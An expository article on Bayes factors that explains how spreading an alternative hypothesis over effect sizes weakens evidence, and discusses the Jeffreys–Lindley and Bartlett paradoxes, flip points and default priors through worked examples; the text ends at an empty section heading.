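# Bayes factors for composite alternatives and how much a small study can establish

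## Bayes factors, point nulls and composite alternatives

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. A Bayes factor of 5 means the data were five times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. Scientists use Bayes factors to weigh evidence for an effect and can also use them to weigh evidence that an effect is absent, which an ordinary significance test does not allow. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) traces the method to a 1935 paper by the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and to Alan Turing, who developed it independently at about the same time. The statistician I. J. Good apparently coined the name in 1958.

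A Bayes factor is simple to calculate when each hypothesis specifies a single effect size. Often only one does, as when "there is no effect" is compared with "there is an effect", which leaves the size open. The analyst must then decide how much weight to give each possible size before calculating how probable the data are under the second hypothesis. In a small study, that decision can change the Bayes factor considerably.

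Suppose a person guesses ten times which side of a screen a picture will appear on, and is right eight times. Blind guessing has a success rate of 0.5. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported experiments of roughly this kind in 2011 as evidence of precognition. Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues (2017) discuss them in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* as a case where the question is whether there is any effect at all.

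### Prior odds, posterior odds and the factor between them

The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. If only two hypotheses are in play and the first has probability 0.2, its odds are 1 to 4. Write H0 for the null hypothesis, here that the guesser's success rate is exactly 0.5, and H1 for the alternative. The prior odds are the odds of H1 against H0 before the data come in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them by a multiplication:

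posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

In symbols:

p(H1 | data) / p(H0 | data) = [p(H1) / p(H0)] × [p(data | H1) / p(data | H0)]

The last ratio is the Bayes factor BF10. The first subscript shows which hypothesis is in the numerator, so BF01 is the inverse, and a BF10 of 0.2 is the same finding as a BF01 of 5. Kass and Raftery treat the Bayes factor as the evidence itself because it does not depend on a person's prior odds. A believer in precognition and a sceptic can therefore agree on how much evidence ten guesses provide, even if they still disagree about whether precognition exists.

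Both probabilities in the ratio matter. In 1999 an English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two children. An estimated probability of 1 in 73 million for two cot deaths in one family may have swayed the jury. As Wagenmakers and colleagues recount, the president of the Royal Statistical Society objected that two murders may be even more improbable, and that the small number alone was of little value. Likewise, a result that is improbable under chance counts against chance only if some rival hypothesis made it more probable.

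The Bayes factor also measures only relative support, so it can favour a hypothesis that predicted the data poorly. Wagenmakers and colleagues give an example in which the null fixes the success rate at one value, the alternative gives equal weight to every lower rate, and every trial succeeds. After ten trials, BF01 is 11, whatever the null value is. If that value is 0.5, the evidence favours chance over "worse than chance" by 11 to 1, although the probability of this result under chance is only about one in a thousand.

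### One value against one value

A simple hypothesis fixes the probability of every possible result. "The success rate is exactly 0.5" is a simple hypothesis, and because it is also the null, it is a point null. There are 45 ways to arrange eight successes among ten tries, so under the point null the probability of eight successes is 45 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.044.

Suppose the alternative is also a simple hypothesis, "the success rate is exactly 0.8". The probability of eight successes is then 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or 0.302. Dividing this by the probability under the null hypothesis gives BF10 = 6.9. Statisticians call the probability of the observed data at a given value of the parameter the likelihood of that value, so when both hypotheses are simple the Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio. It can also be calculated one guess at a time. Each correct guess multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each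 wrong one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so eight correct guesses and two wrong ones also give 6.9.

### One value against many

Few people who suspect an effect can name its exact size. A composite alternative allows many values of the parameter, and by itself it gives the data no definite probability: eight successes are likely if the rate is 0.8 and very unlikely if it is 0.2. What completes it is a set of weights on the values, the spread. The probability of the data under the whole hypothesis is then the average of the likelihood over the spread, known as the marginal likelihood:

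p(data | H1) = ∫ p(data | θ) π(θ) dθ

The parameter θ is the success rate, and π(θ) is the weight the spread gives each value of θ. Kass and Raftery stress that the calculation averages over θ, whereas some other tests use the best-fitting value. *Bayes factor hypothesis testing in meta-analyses*, a paper of December 2025, calls the same quantity a weighted average and adds that the result is meaningful only if the weights are realistic.

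Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, calls this the difficult part of the calculation, because the null predicts one value while the theory requires a distribution of plausible values. One of his examples is a study of whether imagining a golf swing for 15 minutes a day improves it. Imagining the swing is unlikely to help more than practising it, so the measured benefit of real practice can serve as the upper limit of a uniform distribution that starts at zero.

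For the ten guesses, the simplest spread gives equal weight to every success rate from 0 to 1. Each possible count of successes, from 0 to 10, then has a probability of 1/11. One way to see this without calculus is to picture a marker dropped at random on a line to set the success rate, then ten more points dropped at random, with those to the left of the marker counted as successes. Because all eleven are dropped in the same way, the marker is equally likely to be in any position from first to last, so every count of successes is equally likely. Eight successes therefore have a probability of 0.091, against 0.044 under chance, which gives BF10 = 2.1.

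Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, derived this test for any suggested chance against "any value from 0 to 1". His K has the null in the numerator, so it is BF01. For eight successes and two failures against an even chance, his formula gives K = 495/1024, or 0.48, the reciprocal of the result above.

### Why 6.9 becomes 2.1

The data are the same and the second alternative includes the first, but it also gives weight to rates that predicted the data badly.

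| Success rate | Probability of 8 in 10 | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.121 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.233 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.302 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.194 | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the probability under chance is constant, BF10 for the composite alternative is the average of the last column over all rates from 0 to 1. Half of the weight lies on rates below 0.5, which contribute only about 3 per cent of the total. Rates above 0.96 also predicted the result worse than chance did, because they made two failures very improbable. The remaining rates, with a little under half of the weight, predicted the result better than chance did, but none has a ratio above 6.9.

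A different spread gives a different average. Someone who rules out rates below 0.5 can put equal weight on the rates from 0.5 to 1, which raises BF10 to 4.0. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code*, a 2018 brain-imaging paper, used this spread to test whether a classifier beat chance. The paper notes that this spread treats perfect success as no less plausible than a rate just above chance, which can seem to favour the null, and it also tries two spreads whose weight falls to zero at a rate of 1. For eight successes in ten, the spread that falls in a straight line gives 3.8, close to the 4.0 from equal weights. Putting equal weight on only the rates from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 6.2. As the spread narrows around a value, the Bayes factor approaches the likelihood ratio for that value, as *Efficiency in sequential testing* (2022) illustrates.

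The loss also shows up guess by guess. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe the Bayes factor as a record of successive forecasts, in which each hypothesis assigns a probability to the next observation given the earlier ones, and the ratios multiply. "Exactly 0.8" gives a correct guess a probability of 0.8 from the start. With equal weights on all rates, the first guess has a probability of 1/2 of being right, just as under chance, so it carries no evidence. (Jeffreys uses this case as a check on his formula.) The probability of another success is 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two, and it reaches 4/5 only after three. If all eight successes come first, BF10 is then 28, against 43 for "exactly 0.8". By that point the composite alternative gives the two failures probabilities of only 1/10 and 2/11, which reduce BF10 to 2.1. A different order of successes and failures would change when the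 losses occur but not the final Bayes factor.

### Two kinds of prior

The word "prior" now has two meanings. It can refer to the prior probability that the guesser has any ability at all, or to the spread of success rates expected if the ability exists. A sceptic may think precognition almost impossible and still hold that, if it were real, the rate would probably be near 0.55. The Bayes factor depends on the spread but not on the prior probability, which affects only the posterior odds. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this dependence on the spread is a defect.

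Neither of the two priors can replace the other. A smooth spread over the rates from 0 to 1 gives a rate of exactly 0.5 zero probability, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single point. Anyone who starts from the spread alone has therefore ruled out the null before seeing any data. Wagenmakers and colleagues conclude that a test of an exact value must give that value its own prior probability.

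### Verbal scales

Jeffreys's scale gives readers a way to judge whether a Bayes factor of 2.1 or 6.9 is large. It grades evidence in steps of half a power of ten, with boundaries at about 3.2, 10, 32 and 100. Most current users round these to 3, 10, 30 and 100, often with milder labels than his. StatLect's web page *Jeffreys scale* credits those labels to a 2014 textbook by Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers.

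| BF10 | Jeffreys' label | Later label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention | Anecdotal |
| 3 to 10 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 10 to 30 | Strong | Strong |
| 30 to 100 | Very strong | Very strong |
| Over 100 | Decisive | Extreme |

Kass and Raftery prefer to call a Bayes factor between 3 and 20 "positive", one between 20 and 150 "strong", and one above 150 "very strong". On all these scales, 2.1 falls in the lowest grade and 6.9 in the next one up.

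The boundaries are conventions. Kass and Raftery call Jeffreys' categories "a rough descriptive statement about standards of evidence". *Approximate Bayes factors* (Raftery, 1996) gives a practical reason for moving the boundaries. Over a range of reasonable spreads, the Bayes factor rarely crosses more than one boundary on the newer scale but often crosses two on Jeffreys'. Dienes defends 3 as a boundary because in his examples it roughly matches the 0.05 significance level when the effect is about as large as expected, though he adds that nothing guarantees the match. Jeffreys thought an error of a factor of 3 in K would seldom matter in practice. The two answers for the ten guesses differ by slightly more than that.

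The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data depends on its prior odds as well as the Bayes factor, so none of the labels describes it. If a hypothesis has prior odds of 1 to 100 and the data give a BF10 of 10, which Jeffreys would call strong, the posterior odds are 1 to 10. That is a probability of about 9 per cent, so the hypothesis is still probably false. With even prior odds, the same Bayes factor gives a probability of 91 per cent. The first hypothesis would need a Bayes factor of 100 to reach even odds. The posterior odds required also depend on the use. Kass and Raftery cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should be enough for a conviction only if the posterior odds are at least 1,000 to 1.

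### Why anyone tests a single value

Some hypotheses specify an exact value. If nobody can see the future, the long-run success rate in a properly run guessing task is exactly 0.5, as it is for an AI system with no ability at a two-choice task. Scientific laws can be just as definite. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote Jeffreys on a breeding experiment that produced 459 plants of one type and 137 of another, where Mendel's 3-to-1 rule predicts 447 and 149. A geneticist would keep predicting 3 to 1 rather than switch to 459 to 137. When nobody takes the exact value seriously, as with the hypothesis that all the candidates in an election are equally popular, Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend estimating the size of the difference instead of testing the hypothesis.

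In other cases the point null is an approximation to "too small to matter". Jeffreys reports an experiment in which W. F. R. Weldon counted fives and sixes in 315,672 throws of dice and found a rate of 0.3377, where fair dice would give 0.3333. The odds were about 1,600 to 1 in favour of a small bias, which probably arose because the pits for the spots made those faces lighter. So the exact value of 1/3 was wrong for those dice, but showing this took hundreds of thousands of throws.

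Researchers who object to treating the null value as exact can test a narrow interval around it instead. In a small study this makes almost no difference. If the null hypothesis for the ten guesses gives equal weight to every rate from 0.49 to 0.51, the probability of eight successes under it rises from 0.0439 to 0.0440.

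## How spreading an alternative over effect sizes weakens the evidence

The Bayes factor in the guessing example fell from 6.9 to 2.1 because of dilution, the loss of evidence that occurs when an alternative puts weight on values that predicted the data badly. The size of the loss depends on the width of the spread and the amount of data. For normally distributed measurements, a short formula gives it.

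### The formula for a normal mean

Suppose 20 golfers practise by imagining their swing, and a researcher measures how much each one improves. To keep the algebra short, assume the standard deviation of improvement across golfers is known, and use it as the unit, so that each measurement has a variance of 1. Let μ be the true mean improvement, n the number of golfers and x̄ the observed mean. The null hypothesis is μ = 0. The alternative gives μ a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, written N(0, τ²). If τ is 1, about two-thirds of the probability lies on effects between −1 and 1.

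All the information in the data about μ is contained in z = √n × x̄, the distance of the observed mean from zero in standard errors. Under the null, z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the alternative, z is also normal with mean 0, but uncertainty about the effect adds k = nτ² to the sampling variance of 1, so the total variance is 1 + k.

Each hypothesis now amounts to one bell curve for z, and the Bayes factor is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the observed z. A normal curve with mean 0 and variance v has height (2πv)^(−1/2) · exp(−z²/2v). Dividing the height for v = 1 + k by the height for v = 1 gives

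BF10 = (1 + k)^(−1/2) · exp[z²k / (2(1 + k))]

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, uses the inverse of this formula, BF01, and points out that the sample size and the width of the spread affect it only through their product k. So for a given z, doubling τ has the same effect on the Bayes factor as quadrupling n.

### Fit gained and penalty paid

Suppose the 20 golfers improve by 0.56 standard deviations on average, so that z = 2.5. The p-value, the probability under the null of a result at least this far from zero, is 0.012, which most journals would call significant. The single alternative with the highest likelihood is the observed mean, μ = 0.56. Its likelihood ratio against the null is exp(z²/2), or 22.8. Spreading the alternative over a normal distribution of effect sizes always gives a smaller Bayes factor, because it averages the likelihood ratios for all those effect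 sizes, and 22.8 is the largest of them.

| τ | k | Exponential term | (1 + k)^(−1/2) | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 13.5 | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 19.6 | 0.22 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 500 | 22.6 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 22.7 | 0.022 | 0.5 |

The exponential term measures the fit gained by allowing effects other than zero. It equals 1 when τ is zero, where the two hypotheses are identical, and rises towards 22.8 as the spread becomes wide enough to include the observed mean. Most of the increase occurs by τ = 1.

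The other term is the penalty for the width of the spread. Statisticians call it the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the maxim that the simpler of two explanations is preferable. It equals the standard deviation of μ after seeing the data divided by the standard deviation before. With τ = 1, the 20 measurements reduce the standard deviation of μ from 1 to 0.22, so the factor is 0.22. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) defines the Occam factor as the probability that a value drawn at random from the prior distribution is consistent with the data. By that definition, about one draw in five is consistent with the golfers' results when τ is 1, and about one in 22 when τ is 5.

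The same loss is visible in the weights. An effect size predicts the data better than zero does only if it is closer to the observed mean, which here means between 0 and 1.12. With τ = 1, that range holds 37 per cent of the weight. With τ = 5, it holds only 9 per cent, and the rest is on negative effects and effects too large for the data. The very narrow spread, τ = 0.1, weakens the evidence for a different reason. Half of its weight is on positive effects, but nearly all of these are so small that they predict almost the same data as the null.

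### The width that helps the alternative most

Between too narrow and too wide there is a best width. Taking the logarithm of BF10 and differentiating with respect to k gives

d(ln BF10)/dk = [z² − (1 + k)] / [2(1 + k)²]

This is positive while 1 + k is below z² and negative afterwards, so BF10 is largest at k = z² − 1, where the variance of z under the alternative equals the observed z². For z = 2.5 the maximum is at k = 5.25. With 20 golfers this means τ = 0.51, and BF10 is 5.52, only slightly above the 5.5 for τ = 0.5. So even an analyst who chose the width after seeing the data would get less than a quarter of the 22.8 that the best single value gives. Spreads of other shapes have their own maximums.

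If z is between −1 and 1, no positive k satisfies the condition. BF10 then falls below 1 as soon as the spread has any width, so the data favour the null over every normal alternative centred on zero.

The choice of width can even reverse the verdict: for these data BF10 falls below 1 once τ passes about 5.1.

### A limit on the loss

Weight on bad predictions cannot cost more than the weight itself. Take any region of effect sizes and let w be the share of the spread that lies inside it. The marginal likelihood is w times the average likelihood inside the region, plus 1 − w times the average likelihood outside it. The second part cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

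BF10 ≥ w × (BF10 for the region alone)

In the golfers' case, the alternative with τ = 1 puts 17 per cent of its weight on effects between 0.3 and 0.8. An alternative confined to those effects would have a BF10 of 18.8, so the BF10 for the full spread must be at least 17 per cent of that, or 3.2. It is 4.3 because effects outside that range add 1.1.

The bound also limits how much an analyst can gain by narrowing the alternative. A researcher who rules out harm from imagining the swing keeps only the positive half of a symmetrical spread, so w is one half and BF10 can at most double. Here it rises from 4.3 to 8.5. For the ten guesses, ruling out rates below chance raised it from 2.1 to 4.0. If an analyst puts equal weight on ten candidate effect sizes, BF10 is always at least a tenth of what the best of the ten would give alone, however much data come in.

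With a smooth spread, the region that fits the data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows, and w shrinks with it, so there is no such fixed floor. If there is a real effect, this hardly matters when n is large, because the likelihood ratio in favour of the true effect grows exponentially with n while the penalty grows only with √n. When n is small, the penalty can be larger than the gain.

### Small effects in small samples

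Suppose imagining the swing really does help, by 0.3 standard deviations, and the analyst uses τ = 1. Bayes factors from successive observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average logarithm over many repetitions of the study is a fair measure of what a researcher can expect to learn. Huisman (2022), in *Are P-values and Bayes factors valid measures of evidential strength?*, derives it. For a true effect δ and τ = 1,

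average ln BF10 = ½(1 + nδ²) · n/(n + 1) − ½ ln(n + 1)

For δ = 0.3 this is negative from the first observation until n reaches about 28, so until then the study will, on average, produce evidence for a false null hypothesis. The expected support for the null is greatest at n = 1/δ² − 2, which is about nine observations here. The table gives the same quantities for other effects, with each average logarithm converted back into a Bayes factor.

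| True effect | n where the false null does best | Average BF01 there | n where the average turns against the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 2.0 | 89 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 3.7 | 529 |

The misleading evidence is weak in most of these cases. A BF01 of 1.4 or 2.0 is not worth more than a bare mention on Jeffreys' scale, and a reader who treats it that way won't be misled. But when the true effect is 0.1, a study of about 100 people will on average cross the conventional boundary of 3 in favor of the null.

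If a researcher instead names a point alternative of 0.3 in advance and the true effect is 0.3, every observation adds δ²/2 = 0.045 to the average log Bayes factor, beginning with the first. With 20 golfers the average BF10 is 2.5, whereas the spread with τ = 1 gives an average of 1.2 in favour of the null. Reaching an average BF10 of 10 takes 52 observations with the point alternative and 92 with the spread.

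The delay comes from the mismatch between τ and the effect, so a composite alternative with a suitable width avoids it. If τ and the true effect are both 0.3, the average log Bayes factor is ½[k − ln(1 + k)], which is positive for every sample size. Twenty golfers then give an average BF10 of 1.5, and reaching an average of 10 takes 74 observations.

In return for this loss, the spread protects against naming the wrong value. If the true effect is 0.1, the log Bayes factor for a point alternative at 0.3 falls by 0.015 per observation on average, because 0.1 is closer to zero than to 0.3, so more data will only strengthen the case for the null. The spread with τ = 1 will eventually favour the effect, though it takes more than 500 observations.

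### When more data make the Bayes factor less reliable

The average log Bayes factor can hide how often a study favours the null when the effect is real. With a true effect of 0.3, τ = 1 and 20 golfers, the chance that BF10 will exceed 1 is only about one in three. At 28 observations the average log Bayes factor is zero, but the chance is still only 39 per cent, because a minority of studies with large Bayes factors raise the average. A study needs about 43 observations to be as likely to favour the real effect as the null.

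This chance also does not rise steadily with sample size. For an effect of 0.3, it is 26 per cent after one observation and 23 per cent after four, and then it begins to rise. Huisman proves that such a dip occurs for every true effect below about 0.5 when τ is 1. A measure of evidence against the null is stochastically ordered by sample size if, whenever the null is false, a larger sample makes the measure more likely to pass any given threshold. Because of the dip, Bayes factors do not have this property in the normal model, although p-values do.

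The dip lasts longest for small effects. If the true effect is 0.1, the chance of a Bayes factor that favours it falls until n is about 35 and does not return to its starting value until n is about 276. If the effect is 0.05, the chance falls until n is about 100 and recovers only when n is about 1,613. At any sample size, some real effects are small enough that the Bayes factor will favour the null more often than not. At n = 100, these include effects up to about 0.2, a size that is common in psychology.

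Huisman concludes that the Bayes factor is not a valid measure of evidential strength when both the effect and the sample are small. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on what the measure is for. An alternative with τ = 1 gives only 8 per cent of its weight to effects between −0.1 and 0.1. If the true effect is 0.1, the null predicts a small sample better than that alternative does, so a Bayes factor that favours the null is correct. If true effects were instead drawn from N(0, 1), the average log Bayes factor would be ½[n − ln(1 + n)], which favours the alternative from the first observation. The error is to read a Bayes factor against N(0, 1) as one against every non-zero effect. Huisman's figures show how much this error can matter, and it is easy to make when researchers report the result as evidence for "no effect" and leave τ in a footnote.

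### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

When the spread is fixed, the penalty grows with the sample size, but the p-value depends only on z. The Bayes factor and the p-value can therefore support opposite conclusions from the same data. An example is a series of studies of increasing size with τ = 1, each with z = 1.96 and so just significant at the 0.05 level.

| n | Observed mean | Weight on effects that predict better than zero | BF01 |
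|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 39% | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 4.9% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 1.6% | 14.7 |

A conventional test rejects the null in every row. The Bayes factor is slightly against the null at n = 10 but strongly supports it at n = 10,000. The best single alternative has a likelihood ratio of 6.8 against the null in every row, but less of the spread lies near that alternative as n grows. This is because the observed mean has to shrink to keep z at 1.96, and the range of effect sizes that predict the data better than zero shrinks towards zero with it.

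*A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) made the conflict famous. Lindley gave the null a prior probability of one half and spread the rest evenly over an interval. For a result just significant at the 5 per cent level, his table puts the posterior probability of the null at 0.37 for 100 observations, 0.50 for 300, 0.85 for 10,000 and 0.95 for 100,000. With about 300 observations, then, such a result leaves the probability of the null unchanged. Lindley showed that, at a fixed significance level, this probability approaches 1 as the sample grows for almost any spread, provided that the null has some prior probability of its own and the density of the spread stays bounded near the null.

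Lindley also wrote that significance in a small experiment may give very strong reasons to doubt the null, and in his table ten observations lower the null's probability from 0.50 to 0.16. That entry overstates the evidence against the null because his approximation assumes that the observed mean lies well inside the interval over which the alternative spreads the effect size. His figures correspond to an interval of width 1. If it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the just significant mean of ten observations, 0.62, is outside it, and an exact calculation gives the null a probability of 0.34.

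One of Lindley's examples was a set of telepathy experiments with a chance success rate of one in five. A run of 48 trials that was just significant would leave an open-minded reader exactly as undecided as before. A much longer series with one subject, Mrs Stewart, produced 9,410 successes in 37,100 trials, where chance predicts 7,420, and Lindley put the posterior probability of the null at around 10⁻¹⁴⁰. So a large sample does not protect the null when the observed rate stays well away from it. (The calculation rules out a success rate of one in five, but it cannot distinguish telepathy from a faulty procedure or cheating.)

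Jeffreys's name belongs on the paradox because he described it first. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace it through his work from 1935 onwards and argue that he regarded it as a desirable feature of any sensible measure of evidence. Part of his reasoning was that the null is fixed at one value before the data arrive, while an analyst who picks the best-fitting alternative afterwards has chosen it from many. If the null were compared with that alternative, no data could ever support the null. Averaging over the alternative's range of effect sizes allows for this selection.

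They also repeat an argument by I. J. Good that needs no prior distribution. A sceptic names a specific rival to a fair coin, say a rate of 0.57 heads. If 16,700 tosses then give 8,517 heads, a rate of 0.51, the p-value is just below 0.01. But the observed rate is much closer to 0.50 than to 0.57, so the data favour the fair coin over the rival by a factor of about 10⁵¹. For any specific rival named in advance, there is a sample size at which a "significant" result favours the null over that rival.

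Smithson (2019), in *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, objects that data can favour the null over a spread of alternatives while favouring some of those alternatives over the null. With 524 successes in 985 trials and equal weights on all success rates, BF01 is 3.3 in favour of an even chance. Yet the same data favour every rate between 0.510 and 0.553 over an even chance by more than 3 to 1. Smithson calculates that, in the normal model with τ = 1, such conflicts occur in about 13 per cent of samples of 5,000 even when the null is true. Jeffreys' point about selection answers part of this complaint, since nobody named the favoured rates beforehand. It does not help a researcher who had good reason to expect a rate near 0.53 but used the flat spread because it was the default. The resulting BF01 of 3.3 does not compare an even chance with the rates that researcher expected.

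Statisticians also disagree about how often the paradox matters in practice. Jeffreys thought opposite decisions would be very rare. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, calls this too optimistic for an era of huge datasets, and calculates that when τ is 1, a result at the 0.05 level would leave the null with a 95 per cent probability at about 16,800 observations. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) objects that the paradox arises only because the p-value is held fixed, and that actual cases of it become vanishingly rare as samples grow. This is right for real effects of a fixed size, since an effect of 0.3 in 10,000 observations produces a z near 30, not 1.96. But a test at the 0.05 level will reject a true null in one study out of 20, however large the samples are. The strong form of the conflict needs a large sample, as Berger and Sellke (1987)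 noted. When a study of ten or 20 people gives a barely significant result, a Bayes factor with a reasonable spread will usually differ from the p-value in the strength of the evidence but will seldom favour the null.

Lovric proposes resolving the paradox by replacing the point null with a narrow interval. A tiny observed mean in a huge sample still favours the null on the Bayesian calculation, but a conventional test of whether the effect is negligible now agrees. They agree because the significance test now evaluates a different hypothesis, while the Bayes factor behaves as before. Wagenmakers and Ly therefore deny that the point null causes the paradox. They argue that it appears whenever the sceptic's hypothesis concentrates its weight more tightly around zero than the proponent's does.

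### Bartlett's paradox

Lindley's algebra left out a factor of 1/I, the density of an even spread over an interval of width I. The statistician M. S. Bartlett corrected this in a short reply the same year. As Wagenmakers and Ly recount, Lindley accepted the correction, which did not affect his general argument. With the factor restored, the density near the observed mean falls as the interval widens, and the posterior probability of the null rises towards 1 whatever the data are, a result Bartlett called a "silly answer".

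For the golfers' results, BF10 is 0.51 at τ = 10 and 0.051 at τ = 100, and each further tenfold increase in τ divides it by ten. A z of 5 would normally count as overwhelming evidence, but with 20 observations BF10 falls below 1 once τ passes about 60,000. The earlier bound doesn't prevent this, because the weight w on any region that fits the data goes to zero as τ grows.

An analyst who expresses complete ignorance about the effect by weighting all values equally, without limit, will therefore always accept the null. Jeffreys reached this conclusion in 1935, writing that if the range of possible values is effectively infinite, no number of observations will ever establish a difference. His answer was that anyone who seriously suggests that an effect is zero already presumes that it is fairly small if it exists. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) shows that the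 same problem arises when the null is a small interval with a fixed prior probability instead of a point.

Many authors, including Christian Robert in a 1993 paper, have named Bartlett's result after Lindley. Lovric distinguishes Bartlett's paradox, in which the spread grows while the data stay fixed, from the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which the sample grows while the spread stays fixed and the observed effect shrinks to keep the p-value constant. Both increase k at a constant z in the normal formula, which helps explain the confusion. However, using a spread with a defensible finite width removes Bartlett's problem but not the Jeffreys–Lindley conflict.

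Bartlett proposed avoiding the Jeffreys–Lindley conflict by making the spread proportional to 1/√n, reasoning that researchers who collect large samples usually expect small effects. Then k is the same for every sample size, and a given z always produces the same Bayes factor. Wagenmakers and Ly object that sample sizes often depend on funding or convenience. A more damaging objection is that fixing k also limits how large BF01 can be. If k is 1, for example, BF01 can never exceed √2, so even a million observations with a mean of exactly zero would provide almost no evidence for the null.

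## Whether dependence on the spread undermines the Bayes factor

The Bayes factor depends on the spread τ, which the analyst chooses. Some statisticians conclude that the Bayes factor does not measure evidence. They argue that a measure of evidence should depend only on the data and the hypotheses under comparison, and that the Bayes factor mixes the evidence with the analyst's choice.

Whether this argument works depends on whether τ is part of the alternative hypothesis. If the hypothesis is "there is some effect", τ is an addition to it and the argument works. If the hypothesis is "the effect comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1", τ is part of it, and a measure that ignored τ would be faulty. Much of the dispute is about which description fits how researchers use Bayes factors.

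### The flip point

For the golfers' results, BF10 fell below 1 once τ passed about 5.1. In his paper on the reversal paradox, Lovric shows how to find this point for any result. Setting the normal formula equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

(1 + k) ln(1 + k) = z²k

where k is nτ², as before. If z is above 1 or below −1, this equation has exactly one positive solution, which Lovric calls the flip point. Every narrower spread favours the alternative and every wider one favours the null. A result that is significant at the 0.05 level has a z of at least 1.96 in one direction or the other, so every significant result in this model has a flip point.

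| z | p-value | k at the flip point | τ for n = 20 | τ for n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.134 | 5.8 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 1.96 | 0.050 | 41.6 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| 2.0 | 0.046 | 49.4 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | 511 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.003 | 8,093 | 20 | 12.7 |

When z is above about 2, the spread's width at the flip point, in standard errors, nearly equals the likelihood ratio for the best single value. For z = 2.5, the width is 22.6 and the ratio is 22.8. At that width, the penalty for spreading the alternative cancels the largest gain that any single effect size could give. So only an absurdly wide spread can reverse a strong result. With 50 observations and a z of 3, τ would have to exceed 12.7, which means expecting effects of a dozen standard deviations.

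Results near the edge of significance are much easier to reverse. Lovric's main example is a study with 50 observations and a z of 2.0. One analyst uses τ = 0.8 and gets a BF01 of 0.83, slightly in favour of an effect. Another uses τ = 1.5 and gets 1.47, slightly in favour of the null. Lovric regards both widths as scientifically reasonable.

Neither analyst has much evidence, though. No normal spread centred on zero gives these data a BF10 above 2.2, so this reversal happens within the lowest grade of Jeffreys' scale. A large study can produce a more serious reversal. Lovric also considers a trial with 5,000 observations, an observed mean of 0.028 and a z of 1.96. BF01 is 0.62 if τ is 0.05, 7.3 if τ is 0.707 and 20.7 if τ is 2. An analyst who set τ to 0.05 would therefore report weak evidence for an effect, while one who set it to 2 would report strong evidence against it.

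P-values also depend on the analyst's choices, such as whether to count deviations in one direction or both. Lovric is therefore too generous to p-values when he contrasts them with Bayes factors by saying that everyone who analyses the same data gets the same p-value. Bem, for example, reported one-sided p-values for his precognition experiments, and his critics objected that they overstated the evidence.

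### The default spread and small effects

Many researchers do not choose a width and instead use the default in programs such as JASP and the BayesFactor package. This default is known as the JZS spread, after Jeffreys and the statisticians Arnold Zellner and Aloysius Siow. It gives the effect size a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, which has a single peak like a normal distribution but much heavier tails. Half of its weight lies within one scale unit of the centre. Early analyses set the scale to 1, and the usual setting is now 0.707. In Lovric's example with 50 observations, BF01 is 0.9 with a scale of 0.6, almost exactly 1 with the current default and 1.3 with a scale of 1.

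Christian Robert complained in 2016 that the argument for heavy tails does not determine the scale. He wrote that there was no particular reason to set it to 1, so the choice "involves arbitrariness to a rather high degree". Lovric presents the flip point as a precise version of this complaint.

Simonsohn's (2015) *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* raises a more practical objection. He simulated experiments that each had a 50 per cent chance of a significant result, so the smaller effects had larger samples. The default test wrongly supported the null by at least 3 to 1 in about 5 per cent of the experiments when the true effect was 0.64, and about five times as often when it was 0.28. His other example is a Facebook experiment in which showing people pictures of friends who had voted increased voting by 0.39 per cent. The p-value was 0.02, but the default test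 favoured the null by 35 to 1.

The psychologist Jeff Rouder, who helped to design the default test, replied that researchers do not know in advance whether an effect exists, so a comparison of methods has to allow for both possibilities. This is a fair criticism of the simulation, which contained only real effects. But 35 to 1 is still not a good answer to whether the pictures changed anyone's behaviour, because the default alternative puts most of its weight on effects far larger than anyone would expect from a picture on a website. Simonsohn suggests that researchers who get such a result should write that the data support the null more than they support "one mathematically elegant alternative".

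### Different spreads as different hypotheses

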